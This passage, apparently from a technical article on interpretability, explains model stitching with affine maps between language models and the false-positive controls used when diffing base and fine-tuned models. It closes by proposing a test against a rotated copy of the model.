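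### Model stitching is more flexible still

Model stitching connects the first layers of one model to the last layers of another through a learned map. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, use an affine map between residual streams,

h_B ≈ h_A·P + b,

where P can be any matrix. For two models with 4,096 coordinates, this map has 16,781,312 parameters, about twice as many as a rotation. It can stretch some directions and erase others, so it can hide changes in strength that a rotation would leave visible.

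Chen and colleagues trained the map to reproduce the second model's activations, without using its predictions. Passing GPT-2 Small's activations through the map into GPT-2 Medium gave a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for Small alone and 2.77 for Medium alone. The stitched model therefore predicted text about as well as Small, even though Small and Medium have different widths. Good stitching shows that one model can use the other's information, but not that they share coordinates or came from the same checkpoint.

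Training the map on the final task is riskier. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that such maps can produce activations far outside the receiving model's normal range and still perform well. It recommends matching the activations directly as a compromise. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues got high accuracy in small image networks by feeding a late layer of one into a much earlier layer of another. Those layers do different jobs, so the high accuracy doesn't mean that they correspond. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) cites similar results for networks that had learned to rely on different visual cues, which is the sort of difference that model diffing looks for and stitching would miss.

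### Symptoms and false-positive controls

When a mismatch goes undetected, a diff usually makes nearly every weight seem to have changed, activations differ greatly on ordinary text as well as on the fine-tuning topic, and the base model's SAE fails everywhere, yet the two models give almost the same answers. Fine-tuning can also cause widespread small changes, so the warning sign is a large, nearly uniform difference with little effect on behaviour. A reordering confined to the MLPs is easier to miss because the residual stream still looks normal.

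Some diffing papers test for false positives, but the usual control doesn't change either model's coordinates. Kassem and colleagues applied their Delta-Crosscoder to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They measured each feature's relative length, which is 0.5 when its directions are equally long in both models. The values for all non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of these features had a consistent effect on behaviour. This shows that the method doesn't produce false differences between identical models, but it doesn't test basis mismatch, because neither copy was rotated.

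Jiralerspong and Bricken used artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. Their crosscoder found more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder, but it also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts assigned to one model, and others matched no concept. Minder and colleagues showed that a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty can make such errors even when the models' coordinates match, so false positives alone don't show that a pair needs alignment.

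Diffing a model against a copy of itself rotated by a matrix Q would test mismatch directly, but this doesn't appear to be a standard control. It would be easy to add, since Q is known and the correct result is no change. Rotation preserves length, so relative feature lengths would not be enough to judge the result. One would also need to check whether each feature's directions in the two models agree, before and after undoing Q. Running the same test on a rotated copy of the fine-tuned model would then show whether alignment recovers the original diff without removing the real changes.
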